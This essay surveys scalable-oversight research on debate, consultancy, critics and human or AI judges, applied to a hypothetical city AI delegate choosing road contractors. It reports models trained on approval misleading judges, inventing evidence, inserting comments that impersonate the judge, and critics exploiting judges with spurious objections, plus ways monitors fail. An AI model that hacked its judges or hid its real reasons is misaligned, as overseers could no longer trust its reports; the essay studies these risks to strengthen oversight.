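A debater's score rises with the probability the judge finally assigns to that debater's answer, so the debater with the wrong answer has an incentive to mislead. The judge scores points for assigning probability to the right answer. Irving and colleagues originally wanted the debaters to narrow their dispute to a single point that the judge could check. In these experiments the judge reads the whole exchange instead.

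Consultancy removes one of the debaters. The researchers assign the remaining expert, the consultant, the right answer to defend half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and the judge doesn't know which. The consultant may write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge has as much to read as in a debate. The judge can still ask questions, but nobody else will contradict the consultant's replies.

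A delegate that defends its own award to the committee is in the consultant's position, because nobody is arguing for Firm B. Consultancy experiments are therefore the closest evidence on whether its reasons help the committee judge the award. But most consultants defend an answer assigned to them, while the delegate chose its own. Consultants are also wrong half the time, and the city presumably hopes its delegate will be wrong less often.

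Because of the second difference, the percentage of consultancy judges who got the answer right doesn't apply directly to the committee. More useful figures are how often judges accept a consultant's answer when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio for a judge's acceptance.

### Stories that the judge had not read

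Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to act as both experts and judges on questions about short science fiction stories. The experts could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages the experts quoted, which averaged 3.5% of the text in debates.

A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions from the same collection with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their best debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 drafts of each argument so that a second model could pick the most persuasive. They used both human and AI judges, some of whom answered without help.

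| Experiment | Right after debate | Right after consultancy | Right without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human experts, human judges | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 as expert, human judges | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI experts, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI experts, AI judges | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The opponent helped in three of the four rows. The exception is GPT-4 in 2023, which was a poor advocate. It reused quotations and seldom answered the other side's points.

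GPT-4's failures as a consultant are more informative than its average. Judges rejected its answer 87% of the time when it was wrong, but accepted it only 74% of the time when it was right. Human consultants with the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. If they had the right answer in about half the sessions, judges must have accepted roughly 88% of their right answers. The likelihood ratio of a judge's acceptance was therefore about 5.7 for GPT-4 and 2.2 for the human consultants. The humans argued better and convinced judges more often, so a judge's acceptance was weaker evidence that their answer was right. These figures come from only 76 and 96 sessions, but they fit the pessimist's prediction.

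Overconfidence also lowered judges' scores. The scoring rule heavily penalized confident mistakes, and the average judge of a human consultancy would have scored better by declaring the answers equally likely and stopping at once. The penalty for extra rounds explains some of this shortfall. Overconfidence in wrong answers probably explains much of the rest, since judges were too confident after consultancies and were right about three-quarters of the time.

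Michael and colleagues also examined what caused the wrong verdicts. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debate mistakes, the honest debater had overlooked helpful evidence. More skilled debaters would overlook less, whereas a more skilled consultant would hide the evidence better. Judges were also partly at fault in a quarter of the debate mistakes, because they had decided after a single round, before either debater could rebut anything.

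### How certified quotations help the honest side

The accuracy figures from both experiments depend a lot on software that checked debaters' quotations against the story and marked the genuine ones. A debater with the wrong answer could leave out or misread an awkward passage, but couldn't invent a better one. The opponent could quote the missing passage, and the judge would know it was real.

Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can supply verified evidence. Without the software that verifies it, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the real story would have no way to tell which was which.

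The choice of questions also helped the honest side. Both teams kept only questions that every careful reader of the story had answered correctly, so the text always settled the answer and the honest debater only had to find the right lines. Hiding the story also made an opponent more useful, because the judge had read almost none of it and could learn a lot from a missing passage.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), including mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. The judges were AI models weaker than the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. They suggest that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence for the judge rather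 than from helping the judge check an argument.

The city could cheaply copy the quotation software, which would make sure that every line the delegate attributed to a bid, a reference or a site report was really there. But Firm A wrote its own bid, so a genuine quotation from it may show only that A made the claim. Quotations are better evidence when they come from the records of someone with no stake in the award, such as the cities that own A's earlier roads. No quotation can settle how much a longer-lasting road is worth.

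### Consultants who improve

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive their experts were, mainly by changing how many drafts the second model could choose from. Neither model needed information about which answer was right.

AI judges made more mistakes as the AI consultants became more persuasive. Choosing among drafts helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. The researchers think this happened because developers had already trained the models to be honest and helpful, so the models argued well for right answers from the start and had more room to improve on wrong ones.

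If a consultant persuaded the judge every time, whether its answer was right or wrong, the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1. Khan and colleagues' consultants moved towards that ratio but didn't reach it.

In debates, by contrast, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. More persuasive debaters were better at defending both right and wrong answers, but they improved more at defending right ones. The human experts in the 2023 experiment fit the same pattern. Judges did better with them than with GPT-4 in debates and worse in consultancies, though those differences could be chance.

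If the same holds for the city, replacing the delegate with a more persuasive one would make its unopposed statements worth less, and adding an equally persuasive opponent might reverse the effect. But the evidence is about stories with certified quotations, and the models are now more than two years old.

### Claims on which people already have a view

The judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the plot, but councillors often have opinions about, for instance, local firms. To study judges with prior opinions, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several claims about the disease as true or false, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted either as a consultant or as two opposed debaters. GPT-4o had scientific sources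 to cite.

The share of right judgments rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. That drop is about six sessions out of 448, so it is safer to read it as no improvement than as harm. People with mainstream views did get worse after consultancies, falling from 63.4% to about 56%. When they had started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they gave it up 60% of the time.

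The published counts also show how often a judge finished on the consultant's side:

| | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed before the conversation | 62% | 39% | 1.6 |
| Judge agreed after the conversation | 84% | 63% | 1.3 |

GPT-4o's arguments raised the judges' agreement with it by 22 points when it was right and 23 when it was wrong, so they were about equally persuasive either way. The judges' agreement after the arguments was still slightly informative, but only because they already knew something, and it was a little less informative than their agreement beforehand. A committee that started out 90% confident would become about 93% confident if it agreed with the award before reading the delegate's reasons, and about 92% confident if it agreed after reading them, so it would lose nothing by writing down its own view of the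 bids first.

The newest experiment on people found similar results with a much stronger arguer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The same team had earlier tested models on moral dilemmas, but these questions were about scientific developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Claude argued from its training, with no hidden text or quotation software.

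Across five experiments the team collected 507 human judgments, but only 92 of them belong to the main debate result and 80 to the consultancy result:

| | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people | 57 → 73 |

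Debate corrected far more people than it misled. Yet 53 right answers out of 92 (57.6%) is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also began ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

Two more groups read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. Including their answers from before the discussion, judges were right 190 times out of 324, or 58.6%, up from 48.5%. The improvement probably isn't due to chance, but a judge who is wrong about four times in ten after reading both sides isn't much of a safeguard for a city's road budget.

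The consultancy row is more worrying for the committee. Claude changed the minds of 34 out of 80 people, and the group became much more confident but no more accurate. After a debate, confidence was at least some indication of accuracy. Of the people who read a debate, either in the main experiment or before a human-only group discussion, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time.

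Carro and colleagues also looked at combining several people's judgments. They afterwards sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote, which was right for 62.5% of the groups. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised that to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. Councillors might do better to vote separately after hearing both sides than to talk until they agree.

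An AI judge may not be a good replacement. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models already knew most of the facts, so the debaters could teach them little. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancies.

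### A critic who is free to agree

An opponent assigned to argue for Firm B will object to every award to Firm A, good or bad, so its objection alone is no evidence that the award is bad. The councillors have to judge its arguments. If a critic is free to agree with the delegate, its verdict can be evidence even before anyone reads its argument.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a critic objects to 70% of unacceptable awards and 10% of acceptable ones. If the committee is 90% confident that an award is acceptable, an objection should lower its confidence to about 56%, and the critic's agreement should raise it to about 96%. This works only if the critic is independent, because a copy of the delegate with the same preference for Firm S would also approve of S.

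Elasky and colleagues tested a format like this with AI models in every role. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution without a critic.

That comparison is closer to the delegate's situation than ordinary consultancy is, because the proposer defends an answer it chose. Its unopposed defence made judges more willing to accept its solutions, including wrong ones. Most of those wrong solutions were presumably honest mistakes, so the result is better evidence about a mistaken delegate than about a biased one.

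The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tried, and made no difference in the other two. They scored judges on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the three pairs where the critic helped, it raised this score by 7 to 16 points. Judges with a critic accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones.

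Two things separated the successes from the failures:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge checked what the critic said, for example by working through a counterexample, instead of just reporting that the critic disagreed.

In one of the failed pairs, judges who reached the right verdict without a critic had checked the solution themselves 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%. The judges apparently summarised the disagreement instead of checking the solution. But both failed pairs lacked both features, so the five pairs don't show whether one feature alone would have been enough.

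The committee could test whether its critic meets the first condition by giving it old contracts for roads that have since held up or cracked. The committee can meet the second by having its staff check every objection, which would take less time than checking the delegate's whole statement. If the critic picks out three doubtful claims per award and each takes five minutes to check, checking 200 awards would take 50 hours instead of more than 600.

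The debate also wouldn't need to be long. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. The important difference was between having an independent critic and having none. In the coding experiments, a second consultant with its own solution didn't close that gap.

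However, these were problems whose answers a program could grade, and a counterexample to a piece of code is hard to dispute. The judge can't run code to check an objection that the delegate has given too little weight to a firm's experience.

### Winning by presentation

Finding the flaw in a dishonest argument helps only if the judge gives it more weight than how well each side speaks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Liu and colleagues who ran the quiz experiment, tested this with detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the whole story and were told not to invent facts. The judge hadn't read the story.

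The team then rewrote how one side made its case, to exploit common weaknesses in human judgment, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. The rewritten side was sometimes the one accusing the real culprit and sometimes its opponent. Each of 369 people judged a single debate, either an original or a rewritten one.

Rewriting moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a margin of error from about 3 to 14 points. Verdicts on the same case could therefore differ by about 17 points depending on which side was rewritten. Too few people saw each of the four kinds of rewriting for any one of them to show a clear effect by itself.

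Before showing the debates to people, the team tested each rewritten one on six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge switched towards the rewritten side and none switched away, and otherwise had it written again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of presentation that had already swayed at least one AI judge. Ordinary rhetorical flourishes would probably have less effect, but a delegate could test arguments on simulated councillors in the same way.

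Speaking first seemed to give an even larger advantage. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side opened and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order never changed within a story, so the two in which the truthful side went first may just have been easier. If the effect is real, it would favour the delegate, whose statement the committee reads before anyone objects.

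A minority of judges, 88 people, correctly said which side had used a biased style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence rather than motive or opportunity were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues didn't tell anyone to look for physical evidence, so this doesn't prove that doing so would help, but it does suggest that a committee could ask its members to name the record or measurement that decided their vote.

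Without that kind of discipline, the opponent's help was limited. Judges overall were right only about half the time, even though they had heard an equally able debater with the same facts defend the truth.

### Decisions without an answer key

All of these experiments used questions with known right answers. Carro and colleagues explain that researchers need such answers to measure whether a judge has become more accurate, and that the subjects on which people disagree most strongly often don't have them. Michael and colleagues also warn that debate may work differently on political or ethical questions.

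The award to Firm A would often be unsuitable as a question for these experiments. If A and B are both defensible, neither debater has a lie to expose, and no one could tell afterwards whether the debate had made the committee more accurate. A debate about whether Firm S is acceptable also wouldn't reveal that the delegate favours S.

If the opponent makes a strong case for B, the councillors still learn that the delegate had a real choice, which its own four pages might have concealed. They would then know which contracts to include when they count S's wins.

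Disputes about values are harder. Suppose the delegate says that the city should care most about durability, and the opponent says that it should care most about price. The councillors are supposed to decide that themselves, but they may have had no settled view before they read the arguments. The better speaker may then be supplying the standard by which they judge the arguments. Michael and colleagues raise a similar danger, that a debater could get the judge to accept a framing of the question that works against the judge's interests. In the story experiments, the correct answer didn't depend on what the judge valued.

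A decision on values usually still contains questions of fact, such as whether A finished its last five jobs on time, whether the statement left out A's worst project, and whether the reason given in March fits the award made in May. Somebody can look up the answers, and an opponent who knows where to look should help with these questions much as opponents did in the experiments. The committee would therefore get more from a debate on each question than from one debate on whether A deserved to win.

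The question of what caused the award also has an answer, but an opponent may be no better able to find it than the councillors. In most of these experiments, the expert defended its answer because the researchers had assigned it. Judges who reached the right verdict learned only who committed the crime or what happened in the story, because the debaters' evidence could show them nothing else. Similarly, an opponent that has read every bid can dispute whether A's roads last longer without knowing whether that was why the delegate chose A.

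## What happens when the arguer outgrows its judge

In most of the debate experiments, researchers told a fully trained model what to argue. But a delegate that worked for a city for years would keep changing. Its supplier might release a more capable version every few months, and might train each version on the committee's past decisions, so that it wrote more statements like the ones the councillors had approved.

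A more capable arguer could make better awards as well as write better statements. Training on approval rewards anything that gets a statement approved, including flaws the councillors tend to overlook. *Judge hacking* means winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

### Training on human approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

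The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. In one version, the predicted ratings were based on the judgments of people who had rated similar arguments, and in another they were based on the public's votes on chatbots. The researchers trained a second small model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

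Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

| Training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 2.4 → 1.5 |
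| Public votes on chatbots | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 2.1 → 1.4 |
| Simple tests of programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 3.4 → 2.1 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly got more answers right. The ratios in the last column are calculated as if judges accepted every right answer, so the real ratios were probably lower. In the first row, acceptance could have raised a committee's confidence from 90% to 95.6% before training, but only to 93.3% afterward.

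The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier. But the model's faulty programs often passed the tests the judges had just written, and its programs were also harder to read. The question-answering model already invented evidence before training. Afterwards, its inventions were more believable, and it switched less often from defending one answer to defending the other.

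Nobody had told these models to mislead anyone. One detection method worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code but did little better than guessing on this one.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often. So the problem came from the choice of reward, and the result doesn't imply that every improvement in a model makes its arguments less informative.

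Both models were tiny by today's standards, and three minutes is a short time to check an answer against several thousand words. But a councillor checking four pages of reasons against hundreds of pages of bids may not have much more time per page.

### Adding a critic during training

Models now do much of the judging in training, because people are slow and expensive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied what happens when the judging model is weaker than the one in training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes that it was right. The judge could solve only about two-thirds of the problems itself,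 and it stayed the same throughout training.

Without a critic, the judge approved more solutions as training went on, while fewer were correct. The solver learned to insert comments that pretended to come from the judge or an opponent. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by the 60% mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A city might watch for the same pattern, since minutes that get shorter as approvals rise would be a warning sign that is easy to monitor.

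In the other version, the same model also played a critic, which saw the solution and earned a reward for every vote against that solution. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak instead of falling. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

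A gain of two percentage points is small, but it matters more that the gain lasts. When nobody knows the correct answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then.

In early trials, the critic also hacked the judge by writing longer and longer objections, and it soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting its objections to between 50 and 150 words, though that may be too few to explain a subtle mistake. They think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

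Their critic also stopped agreeing with correct solutions. It was instructed to confirm them, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did. It behaved the same way when it was simply told to argue against the solution. This would be a problem for a city that relied on a critic free to agree with the delegate. If training the critic to win led it to object to 99% of bad awards and 97% of good ones, an objection would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.02, which is almost no evidence that an award is bad.

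The city could instead reward its critic for being right about old contracts whose results are known. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train critics in two ways. A critic rewarded for its own correct verdicts learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, while one rewarded for persuading the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly. The committee might therefore learn more from the critic's verdict and track record than from how persuasive the critic is.

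### Better answers and worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues describe another team's experiment from about the same time that went worse for the judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In some runs the critic first said that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

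Kenton and colleagues suspect that the other team's problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, so that team had limited how much the model could reason, perhaps to leave it something to learn. The problems Kenton and colleagues used left more room for real improvement in both roles. But the two experiments also differed in their models and rules, so this explanation is only a guess.

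The solver got better even though the verdicts got worse. Similarly, a city could end up with better awards but less reason to believe any particular statement. That would be a good result overall if the delegate had no hidden preferences, but the committee would find it harder to tell whether the delegate had any.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as models were trained to win debates. An earlier attempt by other researchers had shown no significant gain. The 2024 debaters defended assigned answers to questions about stories, so they had less freedom than a delegate that picks its own answers.

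Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its verdict to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made up for most of the damage, although its replies relied on capital letters and accusations.

They also trained on a fifth of the problems and tested on new ones. Skill at convincing the judge carried over to the new problems better than skill at mathematics. They suggest that this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If councillors also have much the same weaknesses on every question, a delegate that learned to impress them on road contracts could use the same tricks for school meals and software, although it would have to learn about nutrition and databases separately.

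### How success falls as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the difference in ability. They borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use. Models played games in which an overseer tried to stop an attacker, and each model got one rating as overseer and another as attacker. The ratings predict who wins:

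probability that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model played as well as possible.

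| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success when 400 general points behind | Side that gained more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | Pick the side defending the right answer | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% | Attacker |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | Overseer |

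A judge that picked a side at random would win 50% of the time in debate, while random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher win rate is not directly comparable with theirs. If a judge is right 51.7% of the time whichever side is right, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, which would raise a committee's confidence from 90% to 90.6%.

The overseer's success rate generally falls as the gap in ability between arguer and judge grows, and in debate it settles at about 50%. These estimates already include help for the overseer from a chain of models, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the best chance of success. Every step has to succeed, so four steps with an 85% chance each would work only 52% of the time.

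The ratings come from real games between existing models, but the success rates at a 400-point gap come from extending straight lines fitted to those ratings, and the actual trend could curve. People's votes determine the general ratings, so a 400-point gap may also partly reflect how much people like the style of the answers.

Some measured results favour the optimists. In debate, the overseer's rating rose. The debaters' rating stayed flat as they became more capable, probably because one of them always argued for the truth. A delegate with no opponent wouldn't face that check. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers succeeded more often because more of their hidden flaws worked as intended, but they were no better at getting working flaws past the overseer.

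### A flaw that neither side can find

An opponent as able as the delegate might still fail to help the committee. In the earlier example, the delegate gave a false total for 40,000 maintenance records, and the opponent exposed it by repeatedly naming the half that was wrong. This worked only because the opponent could tell which half was wrong.

Suppose instead that the delegate claims 8,051 is a prime number. If it weren't prime, some number from 2 to 89 would divide it, so the delegate splits the claim into two smaller ones. The first is that no number from 2 to 45 divides 8,051, and the second is that no number from 46 to 89 does. The second is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97, and anyone with a calculator can find that out.

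A quick test can show that a number several hundred digits long isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The opponent may then know that one half of the delegate's claim is false but be unable to say which. The delegate may not know either. It can keep splitting its claim, and the opponent can only guess which part is false.

This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it isn't limited to large numbers. People debating physics questions found that the dishonest side could often build a long argument whose flaw an equally capable opponent couldn't locate. Honest arguments can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that they must contain a mistake somewhere.

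Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much. If one of an argument's hundred steps is wrong and the committee checks five at random, it will miss the flaw 95% of the time. A sound argument always passes, so it is only 1.05 times as likely to pass as the flawed one. A delegate could justify an award using a model of road wear with a hundred assumptions, and even an honest engineer who was sure the result was wrong might not be able to say why.

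The committee could make the delegate write out every step in terms that people can check. The debate procedure that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2023, which keeps the amount of computation manageable, works roughly this way. But the debaters can then no longer go straight to the one point in dispute, and the full argument could be far too long for anyone to write.

### Putting a probability on every step

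Another solution lets the opponent admit that it doesn't know where the flaw is. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one AI system, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator says how likely that answer is to be right.
2. The prover breaks its argument into a few smaller claims.
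3. The estimator gives a probability that each claim is true.
4. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is small enough for a person to check.

The prover gains by correctly pointing out errors in the estimator's probabilities, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose the prover gives ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Under the old rules, the opponent would have to name the false one and would usually fail. Here the estimator can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true. The claim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimator will be off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing from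 an argument whose flaw it can't find itself.

An honest prover does better because its claims are true. If the estimator gives one of them a low probability, the prover can challenge that probability as too low and continue until a person confirms the claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator, however powerful. They also prove that an honest estimator can, on average, match a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power than its opponent, even when neither can tell whether the smaller claims are true.

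A suitable argument must be *stable*, which means that small doubts about its parts can't cause a large doubt about its conclusion:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part is wrong

The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose 8 of Firm A's 12 past customers were satisfied, and the delegate claims that most were. The claim is wrong only if at least two of those eight were misclassified, so ρ is 4. If the delegate needed all 12 customers to be satisfied, one misclassification would be enough to make the claim wrong, and ρ would be 12. If each customer has a 1% chance of being misclassified, the claim about most customers would be wrong at most 4% of the time, and the claim about all of them at most 12%.

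The prover must also know the right answer to every smaller claim, and the person at the end must judge correctly. The number of claims at each step has to stay small, because each extra one multiplies the estimator's worst-case computation by about eight. The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is 1 ÷ ρ^(levels + 1), so it shrinks quickly as levels are added. With five levels and a ρ of 4, it is 1/4,096, which a developer would probably struggle to detect in a noisy training run.

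If an argument is unstable, an estimator can defeat it even when it is true. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore treats the protocol as safe for every question but useful only for those with stable arguments. Many awards would depend on unstable ones. A large lead based on many separate records is stable, but a narrow lead in a weighted score could vanish if any one of ten scores changed slightly. So the protocol would help least when choosing either Firm A or Firm B would be defensible, which is also when an AI could most easily act on a hidden preference.

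An early version of the theory's main proof contained an error, which three of the team later found and fixed. Making the protocol work in practice may be harder still. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe what they call the first end-to-end trial of the protocol with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

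### Mistakes that judges share

All these methods eventually depend on a judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reviews 12 debates about logic problems that its strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge itself made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw. On a set of factual questions, six of the 12 mistakes examined came from ambiguous wording that the dishonest debater had interpreted in its own favour.

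A judge's random mistakes matter less in training because they should cancel out over many examples. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore focuses on systematic mistakes, such as those caused by bias or emotion. A model in training can earn rewards from the same one again and again.

A jury can be more reliable than a single judge, but it can also be less reliable if an arguer finds a bias its members share. Suppose 11 councillors decide by majority vote and make their mistakes independently. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. But if the arguer finds a bias that makes each of them wrong 60% of the time, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time, compared with 40% for a single councillor.

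AI judges seem especially likely to share mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the ten juries built from the best judges scored between 88.8% and 89.6%, while one strong model scored 89.55% alone. Results got worse when judges discussed their verdicts, because a confident judge could talk another out of a correct one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one judging model was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language models from different companies repeated the mistake in 82 of them.

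*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that a jury whose members had been picked to balance one another's biases was much less sensitive to superficial features of an answer than single judges were. But apologies in an answer and the order in which answers appeared could still sway the jury.

Human judges may make mistakes more independently of one another than models do. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran on scientific developments, majority votes of three people did almost as well as they would have if the judges had been fully independent. But the figures behind that comparison may not cover exactly the same people, and nobody had trained the debaters on those judges' weaknesses. A delegate that had spent years learning what persuades one committee might find mistakes that all its members make, so the city would do well to replace some members regularly.

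### How far the trend reaches

The measurements support the pessimists when a delegate argues alone and its training rewards approval. Approval then becomes weaker evidence that the delegate is right, and this happened even with small models and judges who were trying hard. Still, judges in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted at most 70% of wrong answers, not 99%. A straight line from 47% through 70% would soon reach 99%, but two measurements can't show whether the rise continues or levels off.

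The optimists have better evidence when something other than the judge's approval shapes the arguer. Training on true answers made models more accurate and less misleading, and a restrained critic kept a weak judge useful for much longer. But the tasks had checkable answers, and the judge and arguer in the critic experiment were similar Gemini models. A person overseeing a superhuman system might fail in ways that such a judge does not.

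No experiment has yet tested a superhuman arguer on human reviewers of real decisions, so either side has to extrapolate. The city could at least track whether its councillors are getting worse at telling good awards from bad ones. Each time the supplier updates the delegate, the staff could have it defend a mixture of good and bad awards from old contracts, without telling the councillors which are which. If the councillors kept accepting 95% of the good awards but went from accepting 30% of the bad ones to accepting 60%, the likelihood ratio of their approval would have fallen from 3.2 to 1.6. This test would be reliable only if the delegate couldn't tell it from real work and old contracts were a fair guide to new ones.

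## Whether a stated reason can be tested against the real cause

Having the delegate defend old contracts would show how well the councillors judge its arguments, but not why it chose Firm A. To find that out, the committee could experiment on the delegate instead of weighing the four pages.

An AI delegate is easier to experiment on than an official. If an auditor hands an official last month's bids with one figure changed, the official will remember last month's decision. The city's staff can run a fresh copy of the delegate, with no memory of the original award, as often as they can afford. They could try four tests:

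- Change the factor the delegate gave as its reason, and see whether the award changes.
- Change a factor it didn't mention but that somebody suspects.
- Make it commit to its criteria before it sees the bids.
- Look for a pattern across many awards.

### Changing the stated reason

The delegate says A won because its roads last longer. The staff could cut A's expected road life from 14 years to 11, the same as B's, and run the delegate again. If durability decided the award, B should now win because it is cheaper. If A wins again, the delegate may have had a second honest reason, since A also finishes on time, so the staff should keep removing A's advantages. A delegate that still picks A when A costs more and has no advantages left must have a reason it hasn't stated.

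A single run of each version isn't enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. If the delegate picks A in only 80% of runs on the original bids, it will pick B in the other 20% even though the bids haven't changed. The staff might run each version fifty times and compare how often A wins, say 40 times with the original bids and 15 with the altered ones.

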